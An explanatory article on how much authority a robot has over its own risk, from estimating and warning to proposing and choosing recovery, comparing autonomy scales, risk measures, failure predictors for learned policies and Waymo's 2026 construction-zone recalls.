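# How much a robot may do about its own risk: estimating, warning, proposing and choosing recovery, and handing control to an operator

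## The four grades and the scales they resemble

A robot that works outside a factory cage meets conditions that can damage it or hurt someone, such as a steep slope, a load near the limit of its arm, a person coming round a corner or a radio link that drops out. Managing that risk means noticing the danger, judging how serious it is, thinking of a remedy and carrying it out. Engineers can leave all of this to a person, hand it all to the robot, or divide it between the two.

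The robot's role in handling its own risk can be divided into four grades. At Grade 1 the robot estimates the risk, at Grade 2 it warns, at Grade 3 it proposes a remedy, and at Grade 4 it selects a remedy and carries it out. No published standard appears to use exactly these four grades. They are a convenient way to organize the subject, and they borrow a good deal from older scales that divide it differently.

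### Eight seconds from a ramp

For example, a tracked robot with an arm might be inspecting a disused plant, driving at 0.5 m/s. A remote operator supervises it and three others. (The *operator* is the person responsible for supervising the robot, whether on site or far away.) The robot is four metres from a ramp that is too steep for it, and at its present speed it will get there in eight seconds. The operator is watching one of the other robots.

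At Grade 1, estimating, the robot computes how risky its situation is and makes the figure available. It measures the slope, accounts for its centre of mass with the arm half raised, and shows on the operator's screen that it has a 30 per cent chance of tipping over. Then it keeps driving. The robot leaves everything else to people, who do nothing in this example.

A Grade 2 robot also decides when to warn the operator about a risk. When its risk estimate crosses a threshold, an alarm sounds, and the operator turns to the right screen with perhaps six seconds left and no suggestion of what to do.

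At Grade 3, proposing, the robot sends one or more remedies with its alarm, such as stopping where it is, or folding its arm and taking the corridor on the left. The operator approves one, changes it or rejects them all. The designers still have to decide what the robot does while it waits, because if it keeps moving, it could reach the ramp before the operator answers.

At Grade 4 (selecting), the robot brakes, folds the arm and takes the corridor without prior approval. The operator may learn of this at once or only from the log.

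The machine could be identical in all four cases, down to the last line of its navigation software. What changes is its *authority*: what it may do without a new human decision, as opposed to what it is able to do. A Grade 2 robot may carry a perfectly good program for backing away from ramps and have no permission to run it. (How an organisation should set that permission is a separate and harder matter.)

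The operator has less than the full eight seconds to act. The *time budget* runs from the first usable warning to the last moment when action still helps. If the robot needs half a metre to stop, a warning at 4 m leaves 3.5 m of travel, or seven seconds, and a warning at 2 m leaves three seconds. If the operator takes the controls and steers round the ramp by hand, that transfer of control is a *handover*, and the return of control to the robot is a *hand-back*. Roboticists also use "handover" for passing a cup or a tool to a person, which is a separate subject.

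### Risk, failure and safe states

*Risk* means the probability of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. A 10 per cent chance of tipping over is a much greater risk above an occupied walkway than in an empty hall. Risk also differs from the probability of failing the task. A robot that refuses a ramp and returns without its photographs has failed without harming anyone, while one that photographs every valve on its list may tear a live cable off the wall on the way. This difference matters when a robot relies on a *failure predictor*, a program that scores, during execution, how likely the current run is to fail. To turn that score into a risk figure, someone has to work out which failures do harm, and how much.

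A robot's risk estimates are *calibrated* when events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. If it reports a 10 per cent chance of tipping over at each of a hundred ramps and drives up them all, it should tip over on about ten. An operator's trust is calibrated when reliance on the robot matches the robot's actual reliability. A robot can fail to warn of a real danger (a *missed alarm*) or warn when there is no danger (a *false alarm*). For a given predictor, lowering the warning threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false alarms.

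A *mitigation* is any action that lowers the probability or severity of harm, such as slowing down, folding the arm or clearing people off the walkway. A *recovery policy* is a narrower term for a controller or procedure meant to bring the robot from a dangerous or failing state, such as tilting with one track on the ramp, back to one from which it can continue or stop safely. If the robot stops, it should do so in a *safe state*, which is a condition it can hold without unacceptable risk. Standing still on a level floor is usually a safe state, but in some places standing still is dangerous.

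The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions (terrain, load, light, people nearby, communication link) in which tests or experience have shown that the robot works safely. Road-vehicle engineers use a similar idea, the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature is "specifically designed to function". The two can differ, since a robot may be designed to handle a 25-degree ramp but never have been tried on one that steep.

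### Ten levels and four stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. Most later scales derive from its ten-level scale. In the form that later writers usually cite, its levels line up with the four grades as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest grade |
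|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | 3 |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | 3 |
| 4 | Suggests one option | 3 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | 3 |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | 4 |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | 4 |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | 4 |
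| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | 4 |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts on its own | 4 |

Most of the fine distinctions here concern how the computer offers a choice and how it reports afterwards. The most important distinction for risk is between levels 5 and 6. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review that applied the ten levels to farm robots, describes level 4 as a robot that proposes an action while the person keeps the authority to choose otherwise, and level 6 as a robot that allows a limited time for a veto before it executes its own decision. If the operator is looking at another screen and doesn't respond, a robot that needs approval does not take the detour, but a robot with a veto window takes it when the window closes. A veto window belongs to Grade 4 because the robot can act without a response from the operator.

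Grades 1 and 2 are not in the table. The ten levels deal with choosing and acting, and cover almost nothing about sensing or interpreting sensor readings. A robot with an excellent estimate of its tipping risk and a robot with no estimate would both be at level 1 if neither offered the operator any options.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) fixed this by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An air traffic display that sorts aircraft by priority automates part of the first stage. Software that recommends a route round bad weather automates part of the third and leaves the fourth to the pilot. In this model, the inspection robot at Grade 1 has highly automated analysis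 but almost no automation in deciding how to respond. Grade 3 partly automates the decision stage, and Grade 4 fully automates both decision and action.

Warning fits the scales less neatly. A robot that sounds an alarm has made a decision, but the decision affects the operator's attention rather than the robot's movements. Warning deserves its own grade because the operator of four robots cannot watch them all at once and depends on each robot to choose when to interrupt.

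Parasuraman and his co-authors also wanted their model to guide design. A designer picks a degree of automation for a stage and asks how it affects the operator's workload and understanding of the situation. The designer then asks how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are, adjusting the degree after each round of questions. They started with the operator because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The model defines the middle of each scale less precisely, giving a designer little guidance there beyond "more" and "less".

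Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, drew up a ten-point framework for robot autonomy, from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, to full autonomy. It divides a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting towards a goal, and defines autonomy as the extent to which the robot does these things without outside control. This suits a machine that moves through an unpredictable building better than a scale built around a computer offering options. But the framework grades how the robot performs its task, and a robot can perform its task very independently while doing nothing about its own risk.

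### What the driving levels leave out

The most familiar scale is the one for cars, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International. It has six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). The important step for risk is from 3 to 4. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a Level 3 feature for slow, dense motorway traffic. When the traffic clears or a snowstorm sets in, the feature alerts the driver in time for them to resume driving. At Level 4 the system itself manoeuvres the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", the road-vehicle term for a safe state. So a Level 3 car does all of the driving, but at the edge of its design domain it only warns the driver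 and relies on them to take over, as a Grade 2 robot does with its operator.

Newly Possible makes a useful distinction between trips where safety depends on the person driving when prompted and trips where only reaching the destination does. Ignoring the prompt may be dangerous on the first kind of trip, while on the second it means a missed appointment. Similarly, whether safety depends on the operator answering a message from the inspection robot is determined by whether the robot can reach a safe state unaided.

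SAE's levels of driving automation exclude warnings, automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control. The levels describe who performs the driving task on a sustained basis, while the braking and stability systems intervene only briefly and leave the driver's job unchanged. This is sensible for classifying who drives, but a car with an excellent collision alarm and emergency brake would still rank at Level 0 if it had no other automation.

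### The closest match comes from spacecraft

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) sets out a six-level scale for satellites, modelled on those for cars and aircraft. It treats risk as something for the machine to handle, in steps much like the four grades. Such a scale suits spacecraft because they are far away, nobody can repair their hardware, and contact with the ground is delayed and interrupted.

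A Level 0 spacecraft takes all its commands from the ground, except that it switches itself into safe mode when it detects an anomaly or a variable out of bounds. At Level 1 the onboard software assesses the spacecraft's condition and surroundings and keeps the ground informed, and operators can check its assessment against other telemetry. This is close to Grade 1, although the assessment need not include a figure for risk. At Level 2 the software forecasts risks and devises mitigations but has no authority to start them. It submits its plans to the operators, who evaluate, modify and approve them. This is almost the same as the wording of Grade 3. At Level 3 the spacecraft acts on its plans for dealing with faults and risks without approval from the ground, as a Grade 4 robot does.

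The same Level 3 spacecraft can propose a new course of action for the mission as a whole, but the ground must still approve it. Baker and Phillips thus grant authority over danger one level earlier than authority over the mission. At Level 4 the software carries out mission plans, and at Level 5 it sets the mission's parameters itself. The four grades have no counterpart to these two levels because they cover only what a robot may do about harm.

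Warning again has no level of its own and would fall somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. Perhaps an alarm is less useful to a satellite that may be out of contact when the danger comes than to a robot whose operator is at a screen all day.

A Level 0 spacecraft, the least autonomous, puts itself into safe mode without asking, while the far more capable software at Level 2 has to wait for approval. Safe mode ranks lower because it involves no selection. One trigger leads to one fixed response, which engineers chose long before launch. The inspection robot might have a tilt switch that cuts its motors at 35 degrees, and that switch could work the same way at Grade 1 or Grade 4. Grade 4 begins where the robot has more than one recovery policy and chooses among them. Baker and Phillips place fixed responses at their lowest level and SAE leaves them outside its levels, so neither scheme rates a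 machine higher for having one.

They also apply the same steps to software on the ground, where the step depends on whether a program or a person analyses the telemetry and decides on the commands. The same applies to robots. The program that estimates the ramp's risk could run on a computer in the operator's room, although the robot would lose it whenever the radio link failed.

Baker and Phillips wrote their levels for lawmakers, officials and the general public, and did not test them. They concede that the descriptions contain undefined terms and give little help to people who build autonomous systems. Their scale still shows that engineers in another field, starting from cars and aircraft, arrived at much the same order of reporting, proposing and acting as the four grades. It is not evidence that a machine at one level is safer than a machine at another.

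### Giving the robot a limit instead of a list

Each scale so far assigns authority by kind of action. *Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning*, an undated project proposal from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that has no results, suggests assigning it by amount of risk. People give the robot high-level goals and bounds on risk instead of a detailed sequence of commands. The robot then optimises its actions to reach the goals within those bounds and responds to unexpected events. It continually reports its risk assessments and accepts new goals or bounds. This is meant to let the robot react without waiting for instructions, and to let robot and human compensate for each other's weaknesses.

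In mathematical terms the robot looks for the plan with the lowest cost among those for which

P(harm) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the bound that the operator has set for that kind of harm. Suppose that Δ is 1 in 1,000 for tipping over during the whole inspection. The ramp takes 40 seconds and carries a 1 in 50 chance of tipping; the corridor takes three minutes and carries a chance of 1 in 5,000. The robot may not take the ramp, however much time it would save. The corridor is open to it and uses up a fifth of the allowance. After five such passages, if the robot adds up the small probabilities as a cautious planner would, the allowance is gone and the robot must go back to the operator for a new bound or a new goal.

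Such a robot does the work of Grade 1 continuously and has the authority of Grade 4 up to the operator's risk limit. This means nobody has to foresee every ramp and write a rule for it, but the limit works only if the robot's risk estimates are well calibrated. If the true risk in the corridor is ten times the robot's estimate, the first passage alone takes the robot to twice the operator's limit, while the running total on the screen is still well below it.

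### The objection to ladders

Many researchers reasonably dislike ladders of this sort, because a system can rank high on one function and low on another, and a single number for the whole machine hides what a user most needs to know. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, which in 178 cases was the degree to which the robot operates without a human operator's involvement.

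This narrow reading causes confusion. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy led people to trust a robot more and another in which it led them to trust it less. They suggest that both findings can be right, because the first study appears to have measured how little people intervened and the second how capable the robot's mind seemed to be. They also reject the assumption that human and robot shares must add up to a fixed total, so that 90 per cent human involvement leaves 10 per cent for the robot. A remotely steered robot and a swarm of drones may both need close human involvement, but the drones pursue goals on their own, while the steered robot would do nothing without its driver. They propose six distinct forms of autonomy instead of one scale.

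*Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes a similar proposal for robots in clinical care. It recommends describing each system on four dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the workflow can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

A grade describes one function in one situation, not the whole robot. SAE levels work the same way. They apply to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can drive at different levels at different times. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes the more general point that an agent that depends on another for one task can still be autonomous from it in other tasks. The inspection robot might have Grade 4 authority over a low battery and drive itself to the charger, have Grade 3 authority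 on ramps, and only warn when people come near. It might also drop from Grade 3 to Grade 2 on ramps while its arm carries a load that nobody has tested on a slope.

This answers most of the objection, but the robot no longer has a single grade, so a buyer gets a table of functions and conditions instead of one number. It also leaves another complaint unanswered. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with complex machinery, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fall short in real operations. A grade sets what the robot may do about the ramp, but only observation can show whether an operator with four screens will look at the right one within six seconds.

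## Estimating risk and recognising the operating limits

The higher grades depend on the robot's risk estimate, such as the 30 per cent on the operator's screen, as much as Grade 1 does, because a robot that underestimates the risk of the ramp will neither sound an alarm nor propose a detour. A good estimate reflects how bad the outcome could be in the present situation. The robot also needs to detect when it has left the conditions in which its estimates hold, which is usually harder.

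### Three boundaries

A robot's operating limits form at least three boundaries, which come from different sources, though engineers speak of them as one.

The *declared operating envelope* is the set of operating conditions that the maker or owner has put in writing. For the inspection robot, these might be dry floors, slopes up to 20 degrees, loads up to 5 kg and a working radio link. A map makes up a large part of a robotaxi's envelope. The map of Northern California from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses lighter shading for the area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025.

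Another boundary, set by physics, surrounds the states from which control can still avoid harm. A state is the robot's position, speed, tilt and whatever else determines what happens next. The inspection robot needs half a metre to stop from 0.5 m/s, so if it is heading for an open hatch at that speed and is 40 cm away, it cannot brake in time. At half the speed it needs roughly a quarter of the distance, so 40 cm is more than enough.

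The last boundary surrounds the conditions that a robot's training examples cover. It matters for robots that run a *learned policy*, a program that turns camera images into movements and that engineers train on examples instead of writing by hand. A robot can be inside any one of the three boundaries and outside another.

| Situation | Inside the declared envelope? | Can control still avoid harm? | Covered by the training data? |
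|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at full speed on a dry, level floor, 40 cm from an open hatch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Creeping up a 25-degree ramp of a kind used in training | No | Yes, by backing down | Yes |
| Reaching for a valve that someone has wrapped in silver insulation | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the robot at the hatch is certain to come to harm. The robot on the ramp has broken a rule but may well reach the top. Nobody has evidence on whether the policy can handle the silver valve or will grab beside it and miss.

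Each boundary also needs a different kind of check. A robot can compare its tilt sensor reading with a written limit of 20 degrees, and it can compute a stopping distance. Deciding whether a camera image resembles the training images is a statistical problem without a clear-cut answer. A written envelope helps only if the robot can sense whether it is inside it. For example, the rule "no people within three metres" depends entirely on detecting people.

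### Expected harm and the worst cases

The simplest way to combine probability and severity into a single figure is *expected harm*, written E[L] for a loss L. It is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

E[L] = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose the inspection robot can cross the plant by two paths. Path A is a gantry above a walkway, with a 2 per cent chance of a fall that would cause 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the owner uses. Path B is a cluttered corridor, with a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck, which would cause 5 units of harm. Expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 on path A and 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 on path B.

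Expected harm cannot distinguish a rare disaster from a frequent nuisance if the products match. A third path with a 40 per cent chance of losing 5 would also score 2, and few owners would think it as bad as the gantry. *Conditional value at risk* separates the two. It is the mean of the worst outcomes, where the analyst chooses what share of all outcomes to count. With a share of 5 per cent, the worst outcomes on path A consist of the 2 per cent of runs that end in a fall and another 3 per cent in which nothing happens, so the mean is

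(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = 40.

On path B, every outcome in the worst 5 per cent is a loss of 5, so the mean is 5. The third path also scores 5. The score depends heavily on the share of outcomes averaged. Over the worst 1 per cent, path A scores 100, and over all outcomes the measure equals expected harm.

A failure predictor ranks the first two paths the other way round, because the chance of failure is 10 per cent on path B and 2 per cent on path A. An operator who relied on it would send the robot over the walkway. Most estimators for robots share this defect to some degree, because they estimate the probability of a failure but not its severity.

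### Models of hazards and motion

Some estimators start from a hazard named by an engineer and compute how close the robot is to it. A common measure is *time to collision*, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a person 6 m away walks towards the inspection robot at 1.5 m/s while the robot drives towards them at 0.5 m/s, the time to collision is three seconds. The calculation is quick and easy to check, but it assumes that both keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. It therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a technician standing beside the route may step backwards into the robot's path.

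Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, consider such physics-based measures insufficient because they leave out how people and machines interact. They want expert systems that imitate human reasoning about risk, for instance with Bayesian networks (diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached) that run fast enough to use while the machine is moving. They acknowledge that two basic problems remain unsolved: which risk factors are relevant, and how to combine them to separate safe from unsafe situations.

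A path can be risky even when no particular obstacle is close. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, in *Explicit Motion Risk Representation*, a conference paper from 2019, define risk as the relative likelihood that the robot will not be able to finish its path. Earlier explicit models mostly gave each location a risk and added up the locations. Xiao and colleagues keep that term and add two more. Actions have their own risk wherever they happen, especially long moves and sharp turns. And some risk depends on the whole route so far. Their example is a drone on a tether, which accompanies a remotely steered ground robot at disaster sites. Two routes can end at the same spot, but on one of them the tether is longer and touches more obstacles on the way. The total is a weighted sum:

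risk(path) = wₐ × (action risk) + wₛ × (state risk) + wₚ × (path-dependent risk).

In the drone example, every element ranges from 0 to 1 and every weight is 1, so a sharp turn can count as much as a near miss with a wall. The equal weights are a convenience, and a user with accident data would presumably choose different ones.

The result is an index, not a probability. A path that scores 6 is more likely to fail than one that scores 3, but not necessarily twice as likely. Xiao and colleagues say this explicitly, and it lets them add up the scores of a path's segments. Probabilities cannot be added in this way. If ten independent segments each have a 20 per cent chance of failure, the sum is 200 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails is 89 per cent. An index is enough for choosing between two routes, but it cannot be used to check a limit such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure,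 and multiplying it by a loss does not give expected harm.

### The robot's own condition

A ramp is more dangerous for a robot with a failing motor than for one with a working motor. Schneider and colleagues distinguish external risk factors, in the robot's surroundings, from internal ones, which include broken components and built-in limitations such as a short sensor range. They propose that a system should continually assess both the risk of its situation and its own safety-related capabilities. One benefit is better performance, because without such an assessment designers must always assume the worst, and a robot with new brakes has to drive as slowly as one with worn brakes.

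A health monitor for the inspection robot might read motor current and temperature, battery voltage, track slip and radio strength, and compare each with its normal range. It would combine the results into a score for each subsystem, such as the left-hand drive, and then work out which abilities depend on the weak part. A hot left-hand motor hardly matters on a level floor, but on a ramp it could leave the robot sliding backwards. The risk of an error varies with the operating situation, as Schneider and colleagues put it, so a list of faults alone is not a risk estimate.

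*Risk Aware Robots* (2019) argues that, without knowledge of their limits, field robots are either too cautious to be useful or unaware of danger. It presents a Health-Tree, which estimates the robot's current condition, and a Skill-Tree, which shows the consequences of using each of its capabilities. The developers tested the system on LAURON V, a walking robot, and on a small drone.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) point out in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* that health readings show a machine's condition at one moment, but not whether any damage will change the outcome of its task.

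### Judging competence before and during a task

In self-assessment of competence, the robot directly estimates whether it can do a particular job in a particular place to a standard that someone has set.

One way is to compare the surroundings with places where the robot has already worked. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, designed such a method for a robot that looks for people indoors. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The program finds the most similar earlier image, measures the distance d between the two lists, and computes

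P(known) = exp(−d² / S²).

Burghouts and colleagues set S so that a typical pair of neighbouring scenes in a large photograph collection, such as a park and a forest, scores 0.5. When P(known) is low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in that place and stores the answer. When P(known) is high, it reuses the answer from the most similar place. They applied this to images that a robot had recorded while driving through an office building. The program asked about the first corridor, extended the answer to the other corridors, and asked again in a laboratory, where desks and chairs hid people from the camera. On a second pass it needed no help. They illustrate the results with pictures but give no accuracy figures. The method also compares places by appearance, so it may miss a hazard that barely changes how a place looks, such as a film of oil on a corridor floor.

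Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, split competence into five factors, in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC):

- how the expected outcomes compare with the required standard;
- how good the planning program is at finding a plan;
- how well the robot's model and data match the world;
- how well its objectives match what the user wants;
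- how it has performed on past tasks.

The framework is mainly for robots that plan with a *Markov decision process*, a model that sets out the possible states, the available actions, and the probability and reward of each result. The robot can use this model to simulate its plan many times before it sets off. If the standard is delivery within ten minutes, the outcome assessment depends on how often the simulated runs beat ten minutes and by how much. Israelsen and colleagues borrow the idea from ordinary engineering, where confidence in a design increases with its safety margin and decreases as its assumptions become more uncertain.

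They worked out computations for two of the five factors, outcomes and planning quality, and tested them on a simulated delivery robot. They only discussed the other three, which include the match between model and world. This is a serious gap because a simulation that runs on a wrong model gives a wrong answer with no sign of the error, and computing that match would reveal it.

Conlon and colleagues fill part of this gap. An estimate from before the start goes stale when debris falls or someone moves a pallet, but constant reassessment wastes computing power. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA), reassesses only when observations depart from predictions:

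1. Before starting, the robot simulates the task and stores a prediction for every time step, in the form of probabilities.
2. From these it computes its confidence that the outcome will beat a target, and reports the figure to the operator.
3. During the task it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment.
4. If the observation is too surprising, it simulates the rest of the task from its present state and reports a new figure.

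The surprise index here is the total probability of every outcome less likely than the one the robot observed. Suppose the simulation gives a 70 per cent chance of no obstacles in view at a given moment, 20 per cent of one, 7 per cent of two and 3 per cent of three. If the robot detects one obstacle, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 and the robot carries on. If it detects two, the index is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used, so the robot reassesses.

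They tested the algorithm in a simulated world of 50 by 50 squares. A vehicle had to deliver cargo to one of three goals past craters, which damaged it, and dust zones, which disturbed its sensors and movement. In the harder condition, the obstacles moved at the tenth time step but the vehicle's map stayed the same. In 100 attempts per condition, a vehicle that reassessed and could switch goals made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed only at the start, and more than one that chose a goal at random. When the obstacles didn't move, reassessing did no better than a single assessment. A second experiment found that the reported confidence changed both when obstacles appeared and when they vanished.

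The test conditions favoured the method. The vehicle's internal model was a copy of the simulator with the same rules of motion, and only its obstacles were out of date. The experiment therefore tests the method with an outdated map, but not with a wrong model of how the vehicle moves. The trigger monitored only the visible craters and dust zones, so it would have missed a change in anything else. Conlon and colleagues left trials on real robots and with human operators for future work.

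### Predicting the failure of learned policies

Many newer robots have no explicit model to simulate. Their controller is a *vision-language-action* policy, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs arm movements. Researchers have therefore built failure predictors that rely on other warning signs.

SAFE predicts failure from the policy's internal activations. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), which builds on SAFE, describes the steps. Engineers run the policy many times and label each run a success or a failure. They train a small network to turn these activations at each moment into a score for eventual failure. They then use successful runs kept out of the training to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of a run.

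FAIL-Detect needs no data from failed runs. Its score, LogpZO, measures how far the current observation departs from those in successful runs. FIPER combines the novelty of observations with the policy's uncertainty about its next action. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), also needs no failure data. It checks for erratic behaviour, meaning inconsistency between the policy's successive plans, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is making progress.

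These methods assess only the present moment, so they can miss a failure that is about to happen, such as when a gripper is well placed above a cup but about to close on the rim. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) add a forecast in *ReAP*. They first train a detector that compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers and turns that list into a risk score between 0 and 1. They then freeze the detector and train a second network to predict the list a few steps later from the present list and the movements that the policy is about to make. The frozen detector scores the predicted list the same way it scores a real one. An alarm goes off if either the present or the predicted score crosses its threshold.

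Liu and colleagues compared these methods on LIBERO-10, a simulated set of household-style manipulation tasks, with two widely used policies. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.6 per cent of its runs and π0 in 80.4 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. The time of the first alarm is expressed as a fraction of the failed run's length, with a missed failure counting as 1.

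| Method | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: mean first alarm | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: mean first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO (FAIL-Detect) | 0.531 | 0.809 | 0.862 | 0.454 |
| FIPER | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.518 |
| SAFE (simpler of two versions) | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.869 | 0.378 |
| ReAP | 0.770 | 0.326 | 0.865 | 0.395 |

With π0, the monitors were almost equally accurate. With OpenVLA, FIPER was the most accurate, but its first alarm came on average four fifths of the way through the run, compared with one third for ReAP. Liu and colleagues prefer a combined score that rewards early alarms as well as correct ones, and ReAP scored highest on it with both policies (0.701 and 0.780, against 0.622 and 0.758 for SAFE). LogpZO scored 0.475 with OpenVLA, slightly below the 0.5 that a monitor would get by never raising an alarm or by raising one at the start of every run.

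In this table, an alarm is early relative to the end of the run. An early alarm counts in the method's favour even if nothing had yet gone wrong, and it counts the same whether the cup broke a second or a minute later. The figures therefore do not give the time budget.

Detecting failures is harder still on tasks outside the training set. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) held back some of the LIBERO-10 tasks and tested detectors on both groups. With OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of LogpZO fell from 0.658 on familiar tasks to 0.545 on unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of a detector that looks for the nearest familiar example fell from 0.758 to 0.639, presumably because every run of a new task, even a successful one, differs from the familiar examples. (LogpZO's 0.658 here and 0.531 in the table come from the same benchmark and policy under different set-ups,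 so comparing scores across papers can mislead.) Park and colleagues propose a detector that learns where in a failed run the trouble began, without anyone marking the moment. They report that it beats the earlier detectors on unfamiliar tasks too, in simulation and on a real arm.

The alarm thresholds of SAFE and related methods have a statistical guarantee, which Park and colleagues state precisely. If a new successful run is statistically interchangeable with the runs used to set the threshold, the chance of a false alarm during that run stays below a level the user picks. The guarantee does not cover missed alarms, and it no longer holds when conditions change.

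SAFECAST is meant to fix this. Rajaprakash and colleagues deliberately added clutter and extra objects to the scenes and reworded the instructions, ran the policy again, and used the new runs for training and for setting thresholds. They tested the result in simulation and on a real Franka arm facing new objects, new tasks and different lighting. Their main score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. On the real arm with π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, both below the 0.73 scored by a rule that labels every run a failure.

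That comparison makes the monitors look worse than they are, because the constant rule scores well only when the arm fails often (the rule's score implies a failure rate of nearly 60 per cent), and an operator learns nothing from an alarm that never stops. The average also covers a very wide range of thresholds, including some that no operator would choose. Still, the comparison shows that F1 is a poor guide here, and that an improvement from 0.41 to 0.54 doesn't prove a monitor is useful. With a different policy, π0-FAST, on the same arm, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and beat the constant rule, which scored 0.77, but SAFE did not beat it.

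### Wrong figures and missing hazards

None of these predictors outputs a calibrated probability of failure or harm. For a failed run, ReAP's training target climbs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, because nobody has marked when the run went wrong. A ReAP score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80 per cent of such runs fail.

Miscalibration can reverse a decision. The gantry was the worse path because it carried a 2 per cent chance of a fall. If the robot estimated that chance at 0.4 per cent, the expected harm would be 0.4 and the gantry would look slightly safer than the corridor. Burghouts and colleagues note that deep-learning models are often overconfident, and a robot that is overconfident about its own abilities tends to underestimate the chance of a fall.

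Checking a risk estimate is slow because the worst harms are rare. A robot with a 2 per cent chance of falling each time it crosses the gantry has a 13 per cent chance of making 100 crossings without a fall. Ruling out a 2 per cent risk with 95 per cent confidence takes about 150 crossings without a fall, all under similar conditions, and ruling out a risk of 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000. Simulation can supply that many crossings, but it calibrates the robot's estimates to the simulator rather than to the real gantry.

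A hazard that nobody has modelled is worse, because the estimate can be well calibrated everywhere else. Suppose a steel floor plate in the plant has rusted from below. The slope and the load are normal, so a motion-risk model has no risks to add up. The motors are healthy. The corridor looks like others the robot has crossed, and each observation matches the simulation. The policy behaves as it does in successful runs, so a failure predictor detects no problem. All four kinds of estimator would report a low risk until the plate gave way.

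### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis became a public example in 2026 of vehicles leaving the conditions they could handle without detecting that they had. They drive themselves, so they have far more authority than a Grade 1 robot, but the fault began with a failure to recognise their operating limits. Waymo gives its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

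One Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, who recalled signs, lights and police in the distance and said the car "sped up". Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

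According to the recall report, the software in the May events failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the first case, the car does not detect that it has left its operating limits and keeps estimating risk as it would in an ordinary lane. In the second, it may have detected the cones but ranked them below another hazard, which is an error in weighing harms. The report does not specify which cause applied to each of the seven cars.

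A similar recall shows more clearly that a car can recognise a danger and still respond too weakly. On faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

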